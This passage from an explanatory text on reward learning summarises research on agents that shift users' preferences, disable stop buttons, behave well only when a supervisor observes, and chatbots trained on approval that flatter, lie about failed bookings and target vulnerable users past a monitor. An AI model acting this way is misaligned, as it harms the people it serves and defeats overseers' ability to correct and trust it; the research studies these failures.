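The problem gets worse when the reward depends on the person's current wishes. Suppose the person wants the robot to reach cell 4, and the robot earns 10 for reaching whichever end they want. Going to cell 4 is worth 8.1. If the robot can persuade the person in one step to want cell 0 instead, it can reach it in one more step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An assistance game rules this out by assuming the person's goal is fixed.

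*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It writes the reward as R_θ, where θ includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the agent's actions change θ. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one +100. The total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him.

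Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person whose preferences can switch only once. If an agent can achieve a higher average reward after the switch than is possible without it, and the agent looks far enough ahead, it will always cause the switch.

A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps recommending it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

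Judging everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing in them. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate each step at −10.

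Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest objective requires every version of the person to prefer the system's behaviour to inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that requirement.

### Preventing an override

An agent may also have a reason to stop people from overriding it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it back in. If the robot learns to treat these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though the person still wants the outside boxes brought in.

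Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop its policy from converging to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns.

Suppose a person stops the corridor robot on half its visits to cell 2, and each stop ends the episode with a reward of 0. In cell 1, the robot can spend one step disabling the stop button.

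| Learner and record | Value of going right from cell 1 | Value of disabling the button |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, stores "stop" when the person stops it | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| SARSA, stores "stop" when the person stops it | 4.05 | 7.29 |
| Q-learning, stores the move it proposed | 4.05 | 7.29 |

When Q-learning stores the stop as an action, it gives "stop" a low value but still uses the best action in cell 2 to value cell 1, so the agent plans as though nobody will stop it again. SARSA averages over what actually happens, including the stops, so it gives disabling the button a higher value than leaving it alone. Q-learning does the same if it stores the proposed move, because the stop is then treated as a result of going right. As with blocked and replaced moves, which action is stored matters as much as which algorithm is used.

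Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps trying every action in every state, and report that a simple change gives SARSA the same property. The agent has to ignore some interruptions to explore enough. In one version of the proof, it ignores them with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the probability is 10% on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. A smaller c lowers these probabilities, but any ignored interruption could let a dangerous action go ahead.

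Langlois and Everitt show that not all on-policy learners adapt to overrides, though the difference between Q-learning and SARSA might suggest that they do. A version of SARSA that updates its values using a fresh draw from its own policy, instead of the action carried out next, ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

One experiment compared four algorithms in a task where the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can do the job honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw to get 1 more. Ten per cent of the time, it ends up in the place it didn't choose. Whenever it works in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent loses 3. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

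| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and SARSA with a fresh draw | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat and is stopped | −2.6 |
| SARSA with the executed action | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat and is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An evolution strategy tests whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. Here it found a policy that behaves well in the simulation, which the supervisor observes, and cheats in reality. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the fresh-draw version arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

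An algorithm that ignores human overrides may also ignore other changes to its actions that it should avoid. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which move to record. With Q-learning, they would record the intended move when drunkenness changes it and the executed move when a human overrides it.

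Some robot systems also count human takeovers in the reward. RLIF's penalty of −1 for each takeover gives the robot a reason to prevent them, which it could do by performing well or by hiding its mistakes. The reward for human control that Peng and colleagues abandoned gave the robot a reason to provoke takeovers.

### Influencing advice about what to try

In tabular Q-learning, advice about exploration gives the agent no reason to influence the adviser, because the advice doesn't change the values the agent eventually learns. If a robot could play a jingle to get better suggestions, playing it would only use up a step. Better suggestions could shorten training, but Q-learning's objective doesn't reward faster learning.

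This is no longer true if the algorithm's values include the guidance. In the earlier corridor with a prize of 6 in cell 0, a mistaken adviser lowered SARSA's value for going right from 8.1 to about 5.6. If the robot could send the adviser away in one step, doing so would be worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, more than the prize (6) or going right with the adviser present (about 5.6). An evolution strategy that scored policies on guided episodes could also favour policies that got better advice.

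The person may also provide rewards. With AutoSERL, for example, somebody still has to mark which attempts succeeded, and those marks are rewards. A robot that could influence them would have the same reason to do so as the robot with the jingle.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chatbots can affect the people who rate them more easily than most robots can. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed the changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour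 felt slightly off.

The update combined several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The Meta chatbots trained to earn hearts are a cleaner test because they differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Their helpfulness scores fell as that weight rose.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied more serious harms with simulated users. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and training then made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

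| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Trying it and enjoying the result | To leave out the harmful consequences |
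| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-style chats, it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded it. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it learned to encourage harm mainly with them while treating the others appropriately. The conversation (the state channel) revealed which users the chatbot could influence, and their ratings (the reward channel) rewarded it for influencing them. Williams and colleagues note that such targeting is harder with paid annotators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its response.

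When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm but improved some benchmark scores.

The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. The agent that moved its feedback blocks a little at a time had also learned a form of influence that its monitor missed.

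None of the users were real, and Williams and colleagues describe the feedback in the risky-choice conversations as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful responses. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot didn't need to plan far ahead. In the one-turn chats, the rating came straight after the response, so even a chatbot that looked only one step ahead would have had a reason to manipulate the user.
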